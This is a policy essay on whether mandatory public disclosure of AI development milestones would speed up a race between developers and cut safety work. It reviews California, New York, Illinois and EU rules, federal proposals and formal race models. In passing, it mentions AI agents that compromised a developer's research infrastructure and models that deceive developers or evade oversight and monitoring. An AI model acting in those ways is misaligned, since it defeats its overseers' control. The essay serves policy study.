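# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Development Milestones: Racing and Safety

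## The argument that disclosure speeds up the race

Mandatory disclosure regulations require companies building advanced AI to report which development milestones they have reached. Supporters want governments and the public to see developments that would otherwise be known only to a few firms. But competitors also read these reports, and some researchers argue that a developer who learns how close its rivals are will hurry and cut safety work to save time. Others argue that rivals can slow down together only if each can see what the others are doing.

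Suppose a law requires a developer to announce publicly when its internal model can do most of its AI research. A company reaches that point and publishes the notice, which gives the date and the result but no techniques or code. If the managers of its closest rival had believed they were half a year ahead, they might now put more chips on their own research automation, drop the second month of testing planned for their next model and reassign the testers. They might equally do nothing, if a new hire had told them the same thing months ago. Or they might conclude that they have lost and switch to selling cheaper specialized products.

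Companies have already published notices much like this one without any law. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met a goal set a year earlier, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Later that month, Anthropic announced that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, and urged other developers to publish similar figures, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making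 such disclosures mandatory (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Research automation attracts this attention because many safety experts fear that it could make AI systems more capable faster than people learn to control them (Fortune, 2026).

### Terms

A milestone is a defined point in AI development, such as a capability threshold, a training run above a set size, or a degree of automation of AI research. Defining that point can be difficult. Anthropic's 26 percent figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, described in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The figure refers to work at AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises. "Recursive self-improvement" has no such agreed scale. OpenAI's *Democratic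 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the phrase for AI development that AI itself accelerates, and reports early signs of it. Press accounts of Anthropic's announcement use it for a model that builds its successor autonomously, which no developer says it has. A law that required an announcement of "recursive self-improvement" would therefore apply today under the first definition but not the second. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, doubts that the automation of AI research will happen as a single recognizable event.

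Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to report specified facts, either to the public or to a named recipient such as a regulator. The recipient matters for racing because rivals cannot react to a filing they never see. A House bill from August 2026 would let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on AI-assisted development. The bill would not make disclosure mandatory, since participation would stay voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

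Status disclosure means saying how far a developer has got, but not how it got there. Method disclosure means publishing the techniques, code or models that produced the progress. The imagined notice above discloses only status, but real notices also reveal something about method. OpenAI reported that its research organization now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which is status. It also reported that its agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, which a competitor could take as advice on where to use its own agents.

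Safety measures are everything a developer does to make a system less dangerous: testing, safeguards, safety research, security, and delaying or withholding a release. A race is a competition in which being first brings an advantage, so each developer gains by going faster than its rivals. Many writers treat a loss of safety as part of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, holds that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. It is clearer to define racing separately from the loss of safety, and to use the term "safety-performance trade-off" for the assumption that effort or time spent on safety lowers the chance of being first.

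### The four links

The case against disclosure treats a true statement about progress as an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. For a milestone announcement to do harm by way of a race, four things have to happen:

1. The law reveals something that rivals did not know.
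2. The news changes how rivals see their position.
3. Rivals speed up.
4. They pay for the extra speed out of safety features.

Any step in this argument can fail even if the others hold. If each of the four steps has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is only about 24 percent.

The more rivals can find out for themselves, the less a disclosure law reveals to them. They can learn a good deal about a released product by using it, but progress inside a company is harder to see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from within the companies can. METR, an independent research organization, gathered such evidence at Anthropic over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports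 METR's findings that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI models Anthropic had not released. A rival who watched only Anthropic's products would have missed much of this.

However, companies already learn about each other's progress without a disclosure law. Bostrom lists hiring a competitor's employees among the ordinary ways firms learn what others know, and OpenAI announced a year in advance when it expected to have its AI research intern. Where companies already publish, a law would add only what they would have withheld. That could be a small amount of information, or it could be the information rivals most want.

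The same announcement can also be good news for one company and bad news for another. A company at 40 percent would learn from a rival's figure of 26 percent that it is ahead, while a company at 5 percent would learn that it is behind. Both inferences require comparable figures, which companies do not publish at present. OpenAI counts agent-workdays, while Anthropic measures the share of work that AI leads. Anthropic wants developers to adopt a public methodology so that readers can compare figures over time and potentially across companies. This would make disclosure more useful to competitors as well as to the public.

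For disclosure to speed up the race, a company that learns it is behind must be able to go faster and must think it worthwhile. A developer already spending all it can raise has little left to add. Advocates of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* rejects this view, arguing that people overestimate the gains from racing and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, so racing may not serve even the racer's own interest. If so, news of a rival's progress is a poor reason to speed up, but a company that believes otherwise may still do so. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company directs its research toward self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. Pachocki also doubts that the field as a whole should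 greatly accelerate such research.

Finally, the argument assumes that developers would speed up by cutting back on safety, but they could also do so with new investment or more chips. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that where it cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth, the bars should take priority. A company can keep such a promise most easily while it is ahead.

### Other routes to more racing, or less

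The four links describe the central mechanism, but disclosure could worsen a race in several more specific ways, some of which skip a link:

- Rivals learn that they are close to the leader, and a company that had settled for second place starts to sprint.
- The announcement shows that a feat is possible, which, as Bostrom observes of the nuclear bomb, can by itself make it likelier that someone else succeeds.
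- The milestone becomes a target, because investors back the company nearest to it and talented staff want to work there.
- Developers game the metric, and rivals who take an inflated figure at face value run harder to match it.
- Methods leak out through a report that the law meant to cover only status.

Others run the opposite way:

- A laggard sees that it cannot catch up and gives up, an effect familiar from the older economic models of patent races that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, review.
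- A company that has been racing against an imagined rival lead discovers that the lead does not exist.
- Disclosure exposes a developer that promised to go slowly and secretly sped up, which makes such promises easier to believe in the first place.
- Legislators, customers and employees learn how far development has gone and press companies for restraint.

Several of these effects are responses to the same event by companies at different distances from the leader. Whether a trailing company speeds up or gives up depends largely on how far behind it turns out to be, so a single rule could provoke one company and discourage another. A leak of methods is different because it makes rivals faster without changing what they want, and they can benefit without cutting any safety work.

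People who worry about disclosure are concerned with rivals seeing a competitor's position, while those who hope openness will let developers slow down together mostly want rivals to see a competitor's conduct, above all whether it has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival stop has reason to stop as well, and long delays in seeing this can keep both firms from stopping. A milestone notice shows that a company has reached a milestone, but not that it has stopped there.

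### The trade-off between speed and safety

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states without qualification the assumption behind the last link, that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) is faster and easier without regard for safety. Formal models tend to assume this trade-off too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) assumes that higher safety standards are costly and slow a developer down, and a race to the bottom on safety follows. Such models can show what the trade-off leads to, but they aren't evidence that it exists.

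*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the clearest recent version of this argument. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which slows it down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that strikes everyone. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

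Firms keep racing once their number passes a critical threshold, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026) reports the researchers' reasoning that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer. Below the same threshold, they can also make AGI safer, because firms have enough for both speed and safety, but above it they raise the risk. A milestone that attracts new investment could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how many firms are competing.

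This is good support for the idea that competition reduces safety when both draw on the same budget, but it supports the argument about disclosure less directly. The model's one result on what firms believe about each other is that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. By the same logic, credible news that a firm is moving faster than expected should make competitors speed up, though this is an inference. The best-known formal result on the effect of information itself comes from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

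Conclusions in this literature also depend on how the model is set up. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players choose how far to take an unsafe activity that threatens all of them past some unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. Polborn and two colleagues found the opposite effect of additional firms in a 2026 model with a budget to divide.

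The trade-off looks small when measured in computing power. Anthropic gave about 6 percent of its AI research computing to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Raj. A company with the same split that moved all its safety computing to other AI research would have only about 6 percent more for that research. Anthropic cautions that computing is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without using many chips.

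The time that safety work takes probably matters more to developers than the money. In a November 2026 post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A developer alarmed by a rival's announcement could save that much time simply by deciding not to delay.

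Even a delay may slow a company less than it appears to. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI reports that the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent over the following week, but that other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra had lost. The company's chips therefore stayed nearly as busy as before.

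In some cases there is no trade-off between safety and speed. If customers will not buy a product that leaks their data or damages their systems, a company needs safety work to compete. Unsafe systems can also slow down the company that builds them. In July OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It had to shut down a service it used for training, and reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. Some research also improves both safety and capabilities. Pachocki writes that concrete advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely intertwined with general AI progress. He gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was key to the first AI assistants.

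These exceptions cover safety features that earn back their cost, but they give much less protection to precautions against rare disasters, such as another month of testing for a failure that nobody has yet seen. Customers cannot tell whether a developer did that testing, and skipping it does the developer no harm until the disaster happens, so a developer in a hurry would probably cut such precautions first. Even if safety budgets stay intact, faster progress leaves everyone, including researchers outside the companies, less time to work out how to make the next systems safe.

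## What developers must disclose today

No law now in force requires AI developers to tell the public that they have reached a capability milestone internally. California and the European Union already have disclosure rules for the most advanced models, and New York and Illinois will follow on January 1, 2027. These rules mainly require developers to publish safety plans, summarize a model's risks at release, and report certain incidents to the authorities. Developers make any required disclosures about unreleased models to government offices, mostly in confidence.

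The United States has no federal equivalent. As CNA explained in September 2026, a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

The three state laws apply to much the same companies. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to a legal comparison on Mondaq, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but projections put the number at about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models.

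### California's SB 53

New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, which explains how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it then applies. The framework also covers how the company protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

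The other document is a transparency report, due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Much of it is basic information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

A company must publish this report when it "deploys" a model, which the statute defines as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore requires no public report, however capable it is.

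SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the filings are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report, but the statute requires it to cover only safety incidents, in anonymized and aggregated form.

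These summaries are the closest thing in current US law to a report on progress inside a company, but they are a poor measure of it because they need only cover catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A company whose AI had taken over most of its research would have to mention this only as far as it affected such a risk.

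The quarterly schedule also leaves gaps. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic's staff could use for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A developer could thus take a model from first internal use to public launch between two filings.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, since three of its four categories apply only after harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially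 increases catastrophic risk. Such a report could reveal a lot about a model's capabilities, but it too is exempt from public records requests.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The statute also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban would not normally cover a company that exaggerated how much of its research is done by AI.

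The legislature's findings mention public awareness of frontier AI capabilities and a need to track the frontier of research, but no section of the law requires a company to report a capability when it reaches one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law, which is that companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and public bodies check their claims. The paper lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California still has to address.

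### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out stricter than SB 53 but moved closer to it when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York also requires confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*).

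The RAISE Act's requirements could still change without new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking powers of the state's Department of Financial Services as broad. The department might use them to require more detail about internal models, although the statute's focus on catastrophic risk would probably limit what it could ask for.

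Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. Developers must publish transparency reports at release, send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalties match New York's. Starting in 2028, developers must also publish a safety framework and have an independent third party audit them every year. Neither of the other states requires such an audit.

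The auditors may see unredacted documents, which could include a great deal about unreleased models. But their task is to check whether the company has followed the law, and the company can bind them to confidentiality and bar them from taking notes or copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A competitor reading these would learn whether the company's safety procedures work as described, but probably not how advanced its models are.

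One provision in Illinois works like a small public milestone notice. From January 2027, a large developer must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers ownership and contact details, and the agency must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Being listed indicates that a company has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This would be no surprise for Google or OpenAI, but rivals could learn that a company they had not expected is working at that scale.

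### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires a company to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of the company learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can be due before training finishes.

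This mandatory disclosure of a milestone gives competitors little information. Developers notify the Commission, which publishes a list of models with "systemic risk" but protects trade secrets. The leading developers passed 10^25 operations years ago, so another notice from one of them shows only that it is still training large models. Models of the same size can also differ widely in what they can do.

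The Act's other duties resemble the American ones. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which discloses some of their methods.

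The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### What rivals can learn from these rules

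Suppose again that a company's internal model can now do most of its AI research. In California, the company would not have to publish anything yet. If it had assessed the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, it would send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services at the next deadline, and from January it would do the same in New York and Illinois. If it planned to offer the model in Europe, it might already have told the European Commission the size of the training run, perhaps before the model could do any research. The company would first publish a document when it released the model, and even then it would not have to say how much of its own research the model does.

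Rivals could still find hints in what the company publishes. If the company tightened its rules for automated research, it would have to publish the new rules and its reasons for the change, and a competitor might guess that the company expected to need them soon. Developers can redact trade secrets, but in California and Illinois they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Risk assessments can show which danger thresholds a model has crossed, although rivals can usually test the model themselves by the time the assessments appear. Confidential filings could also leak.

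However, the announcements that come closest to milestone disclosure were voluntary. These laws did not require OpenAI to announce its automated research intern or Anthropic to publish the share of its research that Claude leads.

Mandatory public disclosure of milestones, in the strict sense, hardly exists, so researchers cannot compare how developers behaved before and after such a law. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and rivals never see its most relevant filings. If developers have not visibly sped up since January 2026, that is almost no evidence of what they would do if they had to publish the same information. Evidence about the effects of public disclosure has to come indirectly, from formal models, laboratory experiments, earlier technology races and the way developers respond to voluntary announcements.

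### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a reporting duty closer to milestone disclosure. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report who owned the model weights, how they protected them, and how the models had performed in safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would have covered companies' plans for the following six months.

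President Biden's order went further than SB 53 in that the government would have learned about a training run before it took place. The information was for federal officials, not the public or competitors. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the Commerce Department never finalized its rule. The 10^26 threshold survives in the three state laws.

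### Proposals closer to milestone reporting

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that covers the automation of AI research. According to DiMolfetta, it would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. The group had outlined such a disclosure duty in August. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would require developers to file quarterly federal disclosures on automated AI research, based on metrics that an auditor could check, and to describe the state of human oversight. Developers would report material changes within four business days, the deadline public companies now have for disclosing a cyberattack that matters to investors.

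A duty like this would be true milestone reporting, since a sudden rise in the share of research done by AI would presumably count as a material change. But the August proposal would make the disclosures confidential. If the government kept them secret, rivals would learn nothing from them, so the first step in the argument about racing would not hold. The public would not learn anything from them directly either.

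OpenAI favored public tracking in September, but its June blueprint for federal law focused on informing policymakers. The company asked the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop standards for independent assessments that would give policymakers "ongoing visibility into progress toward RSI", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

Researchers have also not settled who should receive these disclosures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, 2026) sets out categories of information that could go into either public documents or private reports to regulators, and considers how to reduce the risks of disclosing each.

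Bills in Congress deal more with dangerous behavior than with progress. CNA describes one, called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill" by its sponsor, that would require companies to report behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight. This would fill a gap in the state laws, which mostly require reports only after actual harm. It could also disclose a milestone by accident, because a report that a model had evaded sophisticated monitoring would show that the model could do so. Senators are also considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could seek evidence that companies were taking precautions. The August House bill on AI-assisted development would remain voluntary.

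Federal legislation could also weaken the existing rules. *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, has a section headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". In its blueprint, OpenAI also favors replacing state frontier safety laws with a federal framework, though one similar to the Illinois law.

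For now the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation, and much of it is secret. An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In a letter to President Trump that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected to this secrecy. The objection is consistent with Americans for Responsible Innovation's support for confidential filings, since the public can know what companies have to report without seeing the reports.

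### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The best-known federal commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord's title therefore does not limit it to superhuman systems.

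Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the short text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
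3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Under the first layer, each company should know fairly early when a model reaches a dangerous capability, but the reports go no further than the board. The signatories wrote that these steps would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish the audits or send them to the government. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. These meetings might let competitors learn about each other's progress, although that is not their stated purpose.

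The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The signatories did not settle who the auditors would be or exactly what they would test. The text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

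The accord also does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, even though several technology executives had, shortly before the meeting, suggested slowing down. Nor does it require a company to pause when an audit goes badly. At the signing, Trump presented AI as a contest, saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

If companies follow the accord, it could still weaken the last step in the argument about racing, that hurried developers drop safety checks, because their auditors and boards would be more likely to notice. But rivals have no right to see the audit reports, so a company cannot use the accord to find out whether its competitors are skipping checks.

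### The regimes compared

| Regime and status | What developers report | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Safety framework; risk summaries for released models | Public | Framework changes within 30 days; model reports by release |
| | Risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets |
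| | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, exempt from public records requests | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority for imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Public; Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus independent audits | Public (audits with redactions); state emergency agency and attorney general | Incidents within 72 hours; frameworks and annual audits from 2028 |
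| EU AI Act, in force | Models above 10^25 operations | European Commission, which publishes a list | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or the company knows it will |
| | Serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Ongoing and planned training above 10^26 operations; security; safety test results | Federal government | Ongoing; a proposed rule would have made it quarterly |
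| Americans for Responsible Innovation's August 2026 blueprint, proposal | Automation of AI research; human oversight | Federal government, in confidence | Quarterly; material changes within four business days |
| Federal bill on dangerous behavior, proposal | Behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight | Not specified in CNA's account | On early discovery, according to its sponsor's description |
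| White House Accord, voluntary | Findings of internal teams and outside auditors | Committee of the company's own board | No deadline |

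## Models in which rivals learn each other's capabilities once

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, first appeared as a short technical report in 2013 and was published in a journal in 2016. It concludes that information makes a race more dangerous, whether teams learn about their own capabilities or their rivals'. That conclusion is broader than the paper's formulas support, because in some of the races it describes, letting rivals see each other's capabilities lowers the risk.

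In this model and most of its successors, developers decide only once how much safety to give up, either knowing their rivals' capabilities or not, and then one of them wins. Developers cannot respond to their rivals' later actions, so, as Fudenberg and Koh note, questions about observing and coordinating over time do not arise.

### The original model

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

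The safety level is therefore both the chance of avoiding a disaster and the amount subtracted from a team's capability to give its score in the race. A team with a capability of 1.4 that chooses total safety, a level of 1, scores 0.4. It loses to a team with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.5 and has an even chance of causing a disaster.

The limit μ shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.5, even the least capable team can beat a careful leader by dropping its precautions. If μ is 10, about four in five pairs of teams are too far apart in capability for any cut in safety to change who wins.

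A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own. They do this for three situations that differ in what the teams know.

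**No information.** No team knows any team's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose total safety.

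With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A strong team expects to win and would probably have to live with any risk it adds, while a weak team rarely wins, so extra risk does it little harm. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams, this is x/(1 + e). The danger is serious only when the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak.

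**Public information.** Every team knows every capability, and the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile when s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which its rival has no reason to overtake. If its lead is larger than e, it can choose total safety.

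With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the teams are tied, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain.

### When publicity helps and when it hurts

Armstrong and his colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table gives the results of their formulas for several races.

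| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, teams with no information choose total safety, because μ/(en) is 1. With private information, each team's safety level is half its capability. The more capable of the two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is about 33 percent. With public information, the leader has to cut safety whenever its lead is less than 1. That happens in three quarters of races, and the overall risk rises to 42 percent.

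The fourth row shows the opposite effect. When μ is only 0.5, a team that knows just its own capability always has reason to fear being overtaken, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only a third. The winner's safety level averages 0.22, which gives a risk of 78 percent. When capabilities are public, the average lead is about 0.17, which gives an average safety level of a third with enmity of 0.5. The risk falls to 67 percent because some leaders can see that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

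Publicity therefore does harm in fairly safe races, where capability matters a lot, but helps or makes no difference in the most dangerous ones. The formulas imply that whenever μ is smaller than enmity, e, public information is at least as safe as private information for any number of teams, and safer if e is below 1. With two teams, publicity becomes harmful once μ exceeds 1 if enmity is 1, or about 1.67 if enmity is 0.5.

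When μ is high, public information is more dangerous than private information because the risk falls more slowly as μ rises. Under private information, the winner is risky only if all the teams are weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, the winner is risky if the second team is close behind the first, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

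The last row matters for AI because more than two companies are competing. When five teams each know only their own capabilities, they already cut safety so much that making everyone's capabilities public raises the risk by only half a percentage point.

### What a disclosure law would change

A law requiring developers to publish their milestones would move a race from private toward public information, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table. The law would make only part of that change, because companies already know something about their rivals. A milestone notice also shows only that a developer has passed some point, whereas teams in the model learn each other's exact capabilities.

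No disclosure policy can produce the attractive results in the "no information" column, because they require developers to be ignorant of their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues defended this case as realistic in 2013, arguing that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there, and so were effectively ignorant of their own ability to build it. This is less true of companies that now calculate how much of their research AI performs, although they may still misjudge how far they have to go. If milestone reports were kept secret, each company would still know its own results. Some companies might even learn more about their own position if the law required them to measure research automation, and in the model such knowledge never makes a race safer.

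The model also assumes the safety-performance trade-off. Capabilities are fixed, so a team can improve its score only by taking more risk. The percentages show how much safety developers would give up if taking more risk were their only way to compete, and they are not forecasts for AI companies.

### The winner-takes-all jump

In the 2016 version, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that their findings would be useful in practice only if the results held in more realistic models. The results are fragile, particularly because the team with the higher score always wins in the model, however small the difference.

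*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online post, starts with two players who have equal resources, where whoever spends more on capabilities wins. If they are level, either one can turn an even chance into certain victory by moving a tiny amount of money from safety to capabilities. This adds very little danger for a large gain, so the cut is always worth making. The other player then faces the same choice, and the two keep cutting safety in turn. The post pictures the payoffs as a surface with a cliff.

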